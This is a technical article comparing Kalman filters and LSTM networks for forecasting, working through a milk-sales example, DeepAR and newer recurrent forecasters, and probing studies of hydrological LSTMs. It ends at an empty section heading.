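# Kalman filters combined with recurrent neural networks, and what is lost when an LSTM replaces them in forecasting

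## Latent states, the Kalman filter and the LSTM

A time series is a sequence of measurements at successive times, such as a river's daily flow, a country's quarterly output or the hourly load on an electricity grid. Forecasting uses past values to estimate future ones, either as single numbers or as a range of outcomes with probabilities. One tradition, from statistics and engineering, treats the measurements as noisy readings of an unseen state that changes over time. Its central algorithm is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and which soon ran on the Apollo navigation computer. Another tradition, from machine learning, fits a network of adjustable weights to past data, and the fitting determines what the network stores from one step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, belongs to this tradition.

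A Kalman filter model has few parameters, most of them easy to interpret, and its forecasts come with a variance. However, someone has to specify how the unobserved state changes over time, and that specification may be wrong. An LSTM doesn't need one and can fit patterns that nobody thought to specify, but its thousands of weights have no clear individual meaning. Hybrid models are meant to combine the advantages of both by using a neural network only for the parts of a state model that are hard to specify. The losses in accuracy, interval reliability and parameter interpretability under each approach vary by field and have to be measured.

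### The state space model

A shop's daily milk sales fluctuate around a level of demand that changes more slowly and that nobody observes directly. In a state space model, this level is the latent state. The transition rule gives the distribution of tomorrow's state from today's, and the observation rule links the state to recorded sales. Lin and Michailidis (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models*, write both rules with arbitrary functions and noise. They require only that each state depend on the past solely through the previous state, so once the current state is known, older history adds nothing to the forecast.

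The linear Gaussian version restricts both rules to matrix multiplication plus normally distributed noise:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, Q)$$

$$y_t = C z_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, R)$$

Here $z_t$ is the state, $y_t$ the observation, $A$ the transition matrix and $C$ the matrix that turns a state into an expected observation. Process noise, with variance $Q$, is change in the state itself. For example, a block of flats opens across the road and demand rises permanently. Observation noise, with variance $R$, comes from chance events or measurement errors that don't change the state, such as a street party that empties the shelves one afternoon but doesn't affect demand the next day.

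When A and C both equal 1, the state is a single level that follows a random walk. This is called the local level model. Richer models put more quantities into $z_t$. In the local linear trend model, the state holds a level and a slope. Each step adds the slope to the level, and the slope itself follows a random walk. *SpecKCast* (2026), a paper on speeding up diffusion models, uses this state to forecast a smooth signal whose rate of change varies slowly. Seasonal effects can also be added as further entries in $z_t$.

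### Predict and update

The Kalman filter carries two things forward: an estimate of the state, and the variance P of the error in that estimate. Write $\hat z_{t|t-1}$ for the estimate at time t from observations up to t − 1. The prediction step moves the estimate through the transition and adds process noise to its variance:

$$\hat z_{t|t-1} = A \hat z_{t-1|t-1}, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = A P_{t-1|t-1} A^\top + Q$$

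Then the observation arrives, and the update step corrects the prediction by a share of the forecast error. That share is the Kalman gain:

$$K_t = P_{t|t-1} C^\top \left( C P_{t|t-1} C^\top + R \right)^{-1}$$

$$\hat z_{t|t} = \hat z_{t|t-1} + K_t \left( y_t - C \hat z_{t|t-1} \right), \qquad P_{t|t} = (I - K_t C) P_{t|t-1}$$

For the milk shop, these calculations need only basic arithmetic. Suppose yesterday's estimate of demand was 10 crates with variance 1, Q = 1 and R = 2, and the shop sells 14 crates today.

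Before the doors open, the predicted level is still 10, because the local level model has no drift, but adding Q has raised its variance from 1 to 2. Sales equal the level plus observation noise, so the sales forecast is 10 with variance 2 + 2 = 4, a standard deviation of 2 crates. Actual sales of 14 are two standard deviations above the forecast. The gain is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, so the filter adds half of the error to the level, which becomes 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12, and treats the other half as noise. The variance of the new level is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.

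Tomorrow's forecast is then 12 crates, with a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 from the estimate, one day of process noise and observation noise, respectively. A forecast k days ahead has the same mean and accumulates k days of process noise but only one measurement error, so its variance is 1 + k + 2 = 3 + k. At ten days the variance is 13, and the 95% interval has widened from about ±3.9 crates to about ±7.1.

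The Kalman gain K is chosen to minimise the error variance of the corrected estimate. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *KOSS*, derive its formula by writing that variance as a function of the gain and setting the derivative to zero. With a single level, the variance is (1 − K)²P + K²R, where P is the variance before the update. In the milk example, it would be 1.16 with a gain of 0.3 and 1.36 with a gain of 0.8; the minimum is 1, at a gain of 0.5. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) gives the standard result that, for a given dynamics model, the Kalman filter is the best linear filter, and the best filter of any kind if the noise is Gaussian. This is not guaranteed if the dynamics model is wrong.

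In these equations, the observed value does not affect the variance. If the shop had sold 40 crates, the estimated level would have been 25, but its stated variance would still have been 1. The width of the intervals therefore depends entirely on the assumed model and its noise variances. *SpecKCast* notes that comparing the forecast errors with the stated variance will show whether those noise variances are too low or too high.

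### Constant gain and exponential smoothing

The milk example began with a variance of 1 and ended with a variance of 1. The next day's gain will be 0.5 again, and so will every gain after that. This is a fixed point of the recursion, and Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, give its general formula for the local level model. With q for the ratio Q/R,

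$$K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

At q = 0.5 the square root is 1.5 and the gain is 0.5. A filter that starts with no information about the level approaches this value quickly, with gains of 1, 0.6, 0.524 and 0.506 in its first four steps. Convergence is slowest when q is very small. The level then hardly moves, and the filter averages over a long stretch of the past.

Once the gain is constant, the update reads

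$$\hat z_t = \hat z_{t-1} + K (y_t - \hat z_{t-1}) = (1 - K)\,\hat z_{t-1} + K y_t$$

and this is simple exponential smoothing, one of the oldest forecasting methods in business use. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models*, part of the documentation for the company's statistics software, gives the same two forms with the letter α in place of K. Substituting the equation into itself shows where the name comes from. With a gain of 0.5, today's sales have weight 0.5 in the estimate, yesterday's 0.25, the day before's 0.125, and so on back. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) proves the equivalence and converts the gain into a memory length, −Δt / ln(1 − K), where Δt is the time between observations. That comes to 1.4 days for a gain of 0.5 and 9.5 days for a gain of 0.1.

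Exponential smoothing began without a probability model. *Exponential smoothing*, a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, describes it as a family of algorithms from the 1950s and 1960s for producing point forecasts. The state space version adds the variance, which the smoothing constant alone does not determine. The gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R, so a shop with Q = 1 and R = 2 and a shop with Q = 10 and R = 20 get identical point forecasts from the same data, but the variance of the one-day forecast is 4 in the first shop and 40 in the second.

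### Fitting Q and R

Nobody hands the shopkeeper Q and R. The usual way to find them is maximum likelihood, which picks the values under which the recorded data would have been most probable. Taken head-on, this calls for an integral over every path that the latent state might have followed. Lin and Michailidis show how the filter avoids it. The probability of the whole record is the probability of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. Each factor is a one-step forecast, and the filter produces those anyway. For a single series the log-likelihood is

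$$\ell(Q, R) = -\frac{1}{2} \sum_t \left[ \log (2 \pi F_t) + \frac{e_t^2}{F_t} \right]$$

where $e_t$ is the forecast error and $F_t$ its stated variance (4 in the example). An optimiser tries values of Q and R, runs the filter over the record for each pair, and moves towards a higher total.

A larger variance raises one term and lowers the other. On the day of the 14 crates, with an error of 4 and a variance of 4, the contribution is −3.61. Raising Q to 5 would have made the variance 8 and the contribution −2.96, so a larger Q fits that day better. On a day with an error of 1, the smaller variance fits better, with a contribution of −1.74 against −2.02 for the larger. Roughly speaking, over a long record, the pattern of successive errors determines the ratio Q/R, and the size of the errors determines the scale of Q and R.

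Another way to estimate the parameters is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which treats the latent states as missing data. It alternates between estimating the distribution of the states from the full record, including later observations, and solving for the parameters given that distribution. Both steps have exact formulas in the linear Gaussian model with constant parameters, but mostly not in other models, which is one reason researchers began using neural networks.

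### The LSTM cell

Fen and Undavia (2022) argue in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* that economists already know the simplest recurrent neural network, because it is a linear state space model without the filtering. At each step the network multiplies its previous state by one matrix and the latest observation by another, and adds the results. The state is a single point with no distribution around it. Gradient descent adjusts the matrices until the forecast errors on past data are small.

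Such a network has trouble with long memories. Each step multiplies the state by the same matrix again, and a factor of 1.1 applied a hundred times is nearly 14,000, while a factor of 0.9 applied a hundred times is 0.00003. Old information either swamps the state or vanishes from it. The remedy is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step and uses to scale what passes through. Fen and Undavia themselves use the gated recurrent unit, a later and leaner relative of the LSTM. The LSTM in its common form has three gates and two vectors of memory:

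$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The input $x_t$ holds the latest observation and any other useful data, such as the price of milk or the day of the week. The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices W and U and the vectors b are the weights that training adjusts.

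The forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of each entry in the previous cell vector $c_{t-1}$ to keep. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate values $g_t$ to add to the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell to pass to the hidden vector $h_t$, which a final layer turns into a forecast.

The fifth line is much like exponential smoothing. If the forget and input gates are both held at 0.5 and the candidate equals the latest observation, the cell becomes half its old value plus half the new reading, as in the milk shop (only approximately in a real cell, because of the tanh). But the LSTM's gates can also respond to the data, whereas the Kalman gain of a model with constant parameters follows a course that Q and R fix in advance, regardless of the sales observed. An LSTM's gates can open for a jump in sales on an ordinary Tuesday and stay shut for the same jump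 on a public holiday, without a hand-written rule about holidays.

However, the hidden vector lacks two properties of a filter's state. First, its entries have no assigned meaning or unit, and none of them is the level or the slope. Second, they have no variance. The cell equations carry one point forward and contain nothing that corresponds to P, so a network needs extra outputs or some other addition to produce intervals. If the shop's till breaks and a day's figure is missing, the filter skips the update. The level stays at 12, and its variance grows from 1 to 2, then to 3 the following morning. The LSTM has no separate update step to skip, so somebody has to choose an input for the missing day.

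The LSTM also has many more parameters. The local level model has two, Q and R, apart from its starting values, while an LSTM cell with one input and 40 hidden entries has 6,720 before the final layer. Fen and Undavia built a network to forecast economic growth that has only sixteen entries in its recurrent state but about 17,000 parameters in total. They trained it on 50 countries at once because United States data alone were not enough; a single country's quarterly growth record has about 300 observations.

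### Two things called a state space model

Since 2021 the phrase "state space model" has had a second meaning. It now also covers a family of network layers, of which S4 and Mamba are the best known, that process long sequences at a cost proportional to their length. The attention mechanism in Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compares every position with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the length. After conversion to discrete steps, an S4 layer computes

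$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Mamba uses the same recurrence but computes some of the matrices from the current input. Neither line has a noise term, so there is no Q or R, and there is no distribution over $h_t$. Lin and Michailidis describe these layers as modules that map an input sequence to an output sequence, with no assumption that a latent process generated the data.

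The shared name does reflect a real similarity. With a constant gain, the Kalman filter is a deterministic linear recurrence that takes in observations and outputs state estimates. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* writes it in that form, which is hard to distinguish from an S4 layer. In the filter, however, the transition and the two noise variances determine both the gain and the variance of every forecast. Training sets the S4 layer's matrices directly, and no forecast variance follows from them. It is clearer to reserve "state space model" for the probabilistic kind and refer to S4 and Mamba as layers.

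### What "interpretable" can mean

Forecasters call the local level model interpretable and the LSTM opaque, and they may have any of three properties in mind.

The most obvious is that a Kalman filter's parameters have names and units. In the milk shop example, R is the variance of the random daily fluctuations, in crates squared. Its square root is about 1.4 crates, so a shopkeeper can say if that seems too small.

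Another condition is that the estimate is unique, so that no other setting of the parameters fits the data equally well. Lin and Michailidis assume this condition, called identifiability, before they apply maximum likelihood. Naming a latent state the "level" does not make the model identifiable. If C is also free, doubling the level and halving C leaves the distribution of sales unchanged, so the data cannot determine the level's scale.

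The most demanding property is that a change in the parameter has a predictable effect. Inside the model this is easy to check. Raising R from 2 to 8 lowers the steady gain from 0.5 to about 0.3, so forecasts react more slowly to new sales. Economists usually also want parameters to be policy-invariant, meaning that they stay the same when a government changes its policy, so that the model can predict the effects of the change. Fen and Undavia looked for this indirectly, by fitting models to every country except the one being forecast. Across most models and horizons, these models beat those fitted only to the target country's own past, and they achieved about 80% of the improvement from using all the data. Fen and Undavia read this as evidence of greater policy-invariance. The result is suggestive, but the experiment involved no interventions, and a model can forecast well across countries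 without being able to predict the effect of a new tax.

The properties can also conflict. Fen and Undavia report Pesaran and Smith's 1995 objection that a parameter fitted to many countries at once becomes an average over them and no longer describes any one of them. Pooling may therefore make the parameter more stable but less meaningful.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for point forecasts is the mean squared error, or its square root, which has the same unit as the series. Squaring makes an error of 4 crates count sixteen times as much as an error of 1.

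A probabilistic forecast needs a score for its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten; for tomorrow's milk sales, with mean 12 and variance 4, it is about 14.6 crates. Quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, multiplies the shortfall by q when the outcome lands above the forecast quantile and the excess by 1 − q when it lands below:

$$\rho_q(u) = u \left( q - \mathbf{1}\{u < 0\} \right), \qquad u = y - \hat y^{(q)}$$

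If the shop sells 16 crates, the loss is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, and if it sells 12, the loss is 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26. With these unequal weights, each unit added to the forecast raises the loss by 1 − q when the outcome is below the forecast and lowers it by q when the outcome is above. The two effects balance on average only where the chance of an outcome below the forecast is exactly q. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) states the general result that the true quantile minimises the expected loss over the distribution of outcomes.

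Coverage is a simpler measure: the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. For a 90% interval, such as the 8.7 to 15.3 crates forecast for tomorrow's milk, it should be near 90%. High coverage is easy to reach with very wide intervals, so *A Behavior-Guided Online Probabilistic Forecasting Method for Electric vehicle Charging Loads* (2026) reports the width of its 90% intervals next to their coverage, along with squared error and quantile loss. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) describes these properties more generally as calibration, the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness, the concentration of the forecast distribution.

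Quantile loss mixes the two, so *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports coverage error separately. It compares pre-trained forecasting models on 81 tasks and finds that the average gap between stated and actual coverage ranged from 0.048 for the best model to 0.136 for the worst. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) reports a far larger gap for DeepNPTS, a neural forecaster whose 95% intervals contained the outcome only 66% of the time, against 89% for the paper's own much simpler method. A planner relying on the DeepNPTS intervals would have seen the outcome fall outside them about one time in three, instead of one in twenty.

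## How an LSTM forecasts, and what can be read from its hidden state

An LSTM cell turns a sequence of inputs into a hidden vector. Building a forecaster around it requires choosing the inputs, the form of the forecast and a method for forecasting more than one step ahead. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) specifies all three in a design developed at Amazon, which needed demand forecasts for a very large number of products. This design became the standard LSTM forecaster.

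### DeepAR step by step

At each step, DeepAR takes the previous observation, a set of covariates and a label for the series. Covariates are other quantities that may help the forecast, and DeepAR needs ones whose future values are known, such as the day of the week or a product's age. The label is a short vector of numbers learned during training. It represents a broad product category in Amazon's retail data and the individual series in smaller collections.

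One network has to serve products that sell three units a week and products that sell thirty thousand. DeepAR therefore divides each series by its own scale ν, which is 1 plus the average of its recent values, and multiplies the outputs by ν at the end:

$$h_t = \text{LSTM}(h_{t-1},\; y_{t-1}/\nu,\; x_t)$$

$$\mu_t = \nu \left( w_\mu^\top h_t + b_\mu \right), \qquad \sigma_t = \nu \log \left( 1 + e^{\,w_\sigma^\top h_t + b_\sigma} \right)$$

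Here $x_t$ holds the covariates and the label, and the $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the final layer. The outputs are the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive. For counts, Salinas and colleagues use the negative binomial distribution instead, which covers only whole numbers from zero up and has a variance larger than its mean.

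For the milk shop, with average sales of 10 crates, ν is 11, and today's 14 crates enter the network as 1.27. If the final layer then gives a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.18, tomorrow's forecast is 12.0 crates with a standard deviation of 2.0, the same as the Kalman filter's. The filter's standard deviation followed from Q and R, but DeepAR's is a second output of the network, so it can react to the data. After a day with 40 crates, the filter's variance would not have changed, while DeepAR can widen its forecast if unusual days in the training data tended to come before volatile weeks. DeepAR can also get the width wrong, since no equation ties σ to anything else in the model.

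Training maximises the same log-likelihood used to fit Q and R, but summed over every series in the collection, and all the series share one set of weights. The training examples are windows cut from the series at many starting points. Some windows begin before a product's launch, with zeros for the days before it, so that training also covers how new products start.

Forecasting one day ahead takes a single pass through the network. To forecast the day after that, the network needs tomorrow's sales as an input, and these are not yet known. DeepAR draws a random value from its forecast distribution for tomorrow, say 13.1 crates, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, draws the next day's value, and continues to the end of the horizon. Each repetition produces one possible path of future sales. With 200 paths, the 0.9 quantile for day ten is roughly the 180th smallest of the day-ten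 values. A shopkeeper who orders weekly can also add up the seven days within each path to get quantiles for the weekly total, which can't be calculated from the seven daily quantiles alone.

### Short histories, gaps and long horizons

DeepAR handles the short history of a new product fairly well when it has been trained on thousands of established ones, because the shared weights already contain the usual weekly and yearly patterns. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (2022), which describes a DeepAR system for forecasting staff attendance, gives this as a reason for choosing it. The weak point is the scale factor ν. If a product's only recorded day was a promotion with sales of 30 crates, ν is 31, and DeepAR multiplies every output by about three times the proper amount. A Kalman filter would also start from 30, but with a variance that reflects a single observation. DeepAR has to learn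 from the product's age how uncertain its forecast should be.

When only one series is available, the LSTM can't benefit from pooling. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, describe training on data from just one river as a common mistake in their own field, river flow forecasting.

DeepAR treats missing values like future ones. It fills the gap with a draw from its own forecast and leaves that day out of the likelihood. Salinas and colleagues describe this method but give no results for it. The forecast reflects the uncertainty about the missing day only over many draws, whereas the Kalman filter accounts for it exactly by adding Q to the variance and skipping the update.

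Small errors can compound over long horizons, because the network is trained on true previous values but forecasts from its own samples. Suppose sales are flat at 12 crates a day and the network's one-step mean is 2% too high. The first day's error is about a quarter of a crate, which is hard to notice next to a standard deviation of 2. After thirty days of feeding forecasts back in, the error has grown to a factor of 1.81, and the forecast is nearly 22 crates. A Kalman filter with a transition coefficient of 1.02 instead of 1 would drift in the same way, but a user could find the 1.02 and correct it.

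Salinas and colleagues looked for harm from this mismatch and found none. Mixing the network's own samples into training did not notably improve accuracy either. In *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a model of soil water that they normally train both on the next observation and on free-running forecasts of up to ten days. Without the free-running part, the correlation with soil sensors stayed at 0.82 one day ahead, but at ten days it fell from 0.80 to 0.73. The comparison with DeepAR is loose because their model rolls a state forward and does not feed back sampled observations. Still, the result shows that a model trained only one step ahead can forecast the next day well and do worse at longer horizons.

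### Recurrent forecasters since 2025

The newer recurrent models avoid the feedback loop. TiRex, from 2025, is a forecaster pretrained on a large and varied collection of series, and users apply it to their own data without further fitting. This also solves the problem of short histories in most cases. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that TiRex cuts a series into patches, which are short blocks of consecutive values, and treats future patches as missing. No forecast therefore becomes an input to the next one. A Kalman filter handles missing values by construction, and it calculates a forecast ten days ahead in the same way as it handles ten days of data lost to a broken till. TiRex has to learn to handle such gaps, so its training hides long contiguous stretches of each series.

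TiRex uses the xLSTM, a 2024 revision of the LSTM by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of its inventors. In the variant called sLSTM, the input gate is an exponential function and can exceed 1, and a second quantity $n_t$ keeps a running total of the gate values:

$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \, \frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

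$$\frac{c_t}{n_t} = (1 - k_t)\,\frac{c_{t-1}}{n_{t-1}} + k_t\, g_t, \qquad k_t = \frac{i_t}{f_t n_{t-1} + i_t}$$

which is exponential smoothing with a gain that the network recomputes at every step. If the running total and the forget gate are both 1, an input gate of 1 gives a gain of 0.5, and an input gate of 7.4 gives 0.88, enough for one observation to replace most of the memory. The resemblance to a Kalman gain ends there. The smoothed quantity is a learned candidate value and not the observation, a full model stacks many layers of such memories, and no variance accompanies any of them.

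*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026), the successor to TiRex, forecasts several series jointly and accepts covariates, including ones whose future values are unknown. It is trained with quantile loss and outputs a set of quantiles for each future step. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but unlike DeepAR, the model doesn't produce sample paths, so the quantiles of a weekly total can't be calculated from its output. Removing covariates with known future values lowered its skill score by 1.9 points, from 45.5, over the whole benchmark, and by 6.6 points on the tasks that supply them.

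The recurrent state also keeps the computation per update constant as the history grows, whereas a Transformer's increases. Podest and colleagues ran the model over 32 million steps of synthetic data, about 4,000 times its longest training context, and saw no drift in accuracy. However, the model updates only once every 32-step patch, while a Kalman filter updates after every observation.

*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* calls TiRex the only pretrained forecaster with a recurrent design, but *TempoPFN* (2025) describes another, which uses a linear recurrence and is trained only on synthetic series. Such models fix several of DeepAR's practical faults, but they are no easier to interpret. TiRex-2 uses 38.4 million parameters to forecast a single series, and none of those parameters has a unit of measurement.

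### Attribution and surrogate models

Calling an LSTM opaque is a claim about what people can find out, so researchers can test it. One family of methods, attribution, divides a forecast among its inputs. The method known as integrated gradients compares the actual inputs $x$ with a baseline $x'$, moves from one to the other in small steps, and adds up each input's effect along the way:

$$a_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\big( x' + s\,(x - x') \big)\, ds$$

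$F$ is the forecast, and the contributions $a_j$ sum to the difference between the forecast at $x$ and the forecast at $x'$. If the milk filter has a gain of 0.5 and every earlier day had 10 crates, today's 14 crates contribute 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2 crates against a baseline of 10. The weight of 0.5 is already in the filter's equation, whereas an LSTM's weight changes with the state of its gates, and attribution recovers it for one forecast at a time.

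The contribution attributed to an input depends on the baseline. Against a baseline of zero sales, the same 14 crates contribute 7. Both figures are correct for their baselines, but software often picks the baseline by default. Attribution can show that a forecast depended on last Tuesday's sales, but not what the network stored about that day or whether a price cut credited with a large share of the forecast would raise sales.

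A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the network's forecasts instead of the real data. For example, someone could fit exponential smoothing to the forecasts of a milk-sales LSTM and find that a gain of 0.4 reproduces 95% of their variation. This summarizes ordinary days well, but the remaining 5% may be the public holidays when the gates stay shut, and those may be the reason for using an LSTM at all. The gain is also a parameter of the surrogate, so changing it to 0.3 would not change the network.

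### Looking for soil moisture in an LSTM

Unlike those two methods, a linear probe examines the hidden vector itself. It is a regression, fitted after the network is trained, to predict a known quantity from the network's internal numbers. River flow suits this method because hydrologists know what a good model should track. Rain that falls today may reach the river weeks later, after being stored in the soil or a snowpack. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) reports correlations between single LSTM memory cells and the snow and soil stores of a conventional hydrological model. But an LSTM need not keep each store in a single cell, and may spread the information over many.

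Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, therefore probed the whole cell vector. They trained one LSTM on 669 river catchments in Great Britain. Its inputs were a year of daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, plus 21 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as soil type and terrain. Its only target was the river's flow, and the training data did not include soil moisture or snow depth.

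They then extracted the 64 entries of the cell vector for each day and fitted a probe, a penalised linear regression with the same weights for every catchment, to predict soil moisture from them. The soil moisture values came from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction made by running a land-surface model on past weather. The median correlation between the probe's output and ERA5-Land ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 across the four soil layers. For snow, it was 0.84 over the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. When they fitted a snow probe to all 669 catchments, its weights all shrank to zero, so it could not predict snow.

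A regression with 64 inputs can fit patterns that have little to do with the quantity it is meant to predict, so Lees and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they paired each catchment's soil moisture with another catchment's cell states. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days.

| Soil layer | Median correlation, main result | Reference run for the controls | Another catchment's cell states | Shifted by 180 days |
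|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The scores fall in both controls, and Lees and colleagues conclude that the information is specific to place and time. Cell states from the wrong catchment still score 0.68 to 0.76, presumably because British soils get wet and dry out at roughly the same times. Using the right catchment raises the score by about 0.15.

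The abstract also overstates the fit. It reports R² above 0.8, but the scores are correlations, and a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.72. The linear probe recovers how a catchment's wetness changes over time, but not its average wetness. Replacing the regression with a small neural network largely fixed this, though a more flexible probe is also more likely to find things that the LSTM never represented. The median correlation with satellite estimates of soil moisture was 0.64, which is less damaging to the result than it looks because the satellite product and ERA5-Land correlate with each other at only 0.50.

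As a further control, Lees and colleagues could have run the same regression on recent weather, without an LSTM. The cell states are a fixed function of the weather and the catchment attributes, so they cannot contain information that those inputs lack. Li and colleagues ran a similar control in the southern Great Plains of the United States. Their regression on rainfall history, fitted to the soil sensors, reached a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for a probe on the hidden state of their most opaque model. The regions and data differ, so this result does not refute Lees and colleagues, but it suggests that anything that receives rainfall as an input can fairly easily achieve a high correlation with soil moisture.

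Researchers have examined pretrained forecasters in similar ways. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that linear probes find trends and level shifts in the early layers and changes in spread in the deeper ones, and that periodic structure is among the hardest features to recover.

### Information without the right response

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model that contains soil moisture responds correctly to rain. The state of their model, LandWM, has five named water stores, in millimetres, and 96 free entries. Physical formulas relate the top store to measurements from two satellite systems, and a water balance governs how the stores fill with rain and empty. LandWM was trained without soil moisture values, yet its top store has a median correlation of 0.82 with readings from 28 soil sensors. They then replaced the model's parts one at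 a time.

When neural networks replaced the physical formulas, the model forecast the satellite measurements just as well, but the correlation between its top store and the sensor readings fell to 0.32. A probe fitted to those readings still reached a correlation of 0.81 using the full state. The state therefore still contained information about soil moisture, but extracting it required soil moisture data.

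With the physical formulas restored and a gated recurrent unit in place of the water balance, the top store's correlation with the sensors was again 0.81, but this time its response to rain was wrong. A simulated storm of 20 to 50 mm on a single 9 km grid cell raised the soil's water content by only 0.002 (as a fraction of soil volume), while natural storms of that size had raised it by 0.108 at the sensors. When the simulated storm covered the whole region, the rise was 0.112, close to the measured value. The recurrent network had evidently learned from storms that always covered a large area, and relied on the surrounding cells. LandWM made the opposite error, with a rise of 0.128 for the single cell but only 0.035 for the region. Neither error was visible in the forecasts or the correlations.

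Probes did better in a synthetic world where Li and colleagues knew the true soil moisture. They deleted all the rain and compared each model's change in soil moisture with the true change. Even for the fully opaque model, the change read through a probe matched the true change almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01. The probe readings also ranked places by how fast their soil dried in nearly the right order. With suitable data, a probe can therefore be used to measure a physical rate inside a network that has no parameter for it.

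### From a probe to a parameter

A probe can estimate a quantity from an LSTM's cell state, but it doesn't show how to change the state to set that quantity. In the milk filter, a shopkeeper who knows that a new block of flats will add two crates a day can raise the level by 2, and every future forecast rises by 2. The probe reduces 64 numbers to one, $\hat s = \beta^\top c + b$, and many different cell vectors $c$ give the same $\hat s$. Setting soil moisture to 0.3 therefore leaves 63 dimensions of the cell state undetermined.

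The direction a probe finds may also have no effect on the forecast. Suppose two cells carry identical copies of the soil moisture, which is plausible because training often switches off random parts of a network and so encourages duplicates. If the final layer uses only the first copy and the probe's regression puts its weight on the second, the probe is still perfectly accurate. But raising the second cell changes the probe's reading without changing the forecast.

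This happens in practice, at least in language models. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four language models and found that linear probes often pick out directions with little influence on the output. Only about 1% of the dimensions had much influence, and which ones did depended on the context. Restricting the probes to influential directions improved the median success at steering the output by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced performance at detecting the concept by 3%. The directions that are good for detecting a concept evidently differ from those that are good for steering the output, though not always by much.

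The evidence from forecasting models is more favourable. *EIDOS* (2026) describes a pretrained forecaster in which adding the probe directions for trend or periodicity to the hidden state changes the forecast accordingly, and the change grows smoothly with the amount added. The additions were made in the final layer, where almost no later computation can undo them, so this is the easiest place for such an experiment to succeed. The amount added also has no unit, so finding the amount that corresponds to "two crates a week" requires trying several values and checking the resulting forecasts.

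Constraints and tests are harder still with an LSTM. In a Kalman filter, a modeller can test the hypothesis that demand never changes by fixing Q at zero before fitting and comparing the likelihood with that of the unrestricted model. A probe is a regression fitted after the network is trained, so restricting its weights does not change the network, and the standard errors on those weights describe only the regression. A probe also needs a measured target, which is available for soil moisture but not for the underlying demand for milk.

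The same gap limits independent tests of an LSTM. *HydroTuring* (2026) is a set of 37 tests of whether hydrological models obey physical laws such as the conservation of water. Of these, 26 could not be run on an LSTM flood model, 24 of them because they require evaporation, storage or heat flows that the model does not report. The model passed 5 of the other 11 and failed every test that moved the inputs outside its training range. It ran on partly invented inputs for an average catchment, which may explain some of the failures, but different inputs would not have made it report storage.

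Some hydrologists therefore build the constraint into the cell, so that water entering the memory must either stay there or leave as a counted flow. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), the cell states of such a network in a snowy watershed follow soil moisture estimates closely over time but differ from them on where the ground is wettest. Either could be wrong about the location, because the estimates are partly model output, especially under snow. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026), which also covers mass-conserving networks, concludes more generally that predictive success does not single out one physical arrangement of stores. Conservation guarantees that the cell contains an amount of water, but it does not identify which physical store that water belongs to.

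## Linear state models whose parameters a recurrent network supplies

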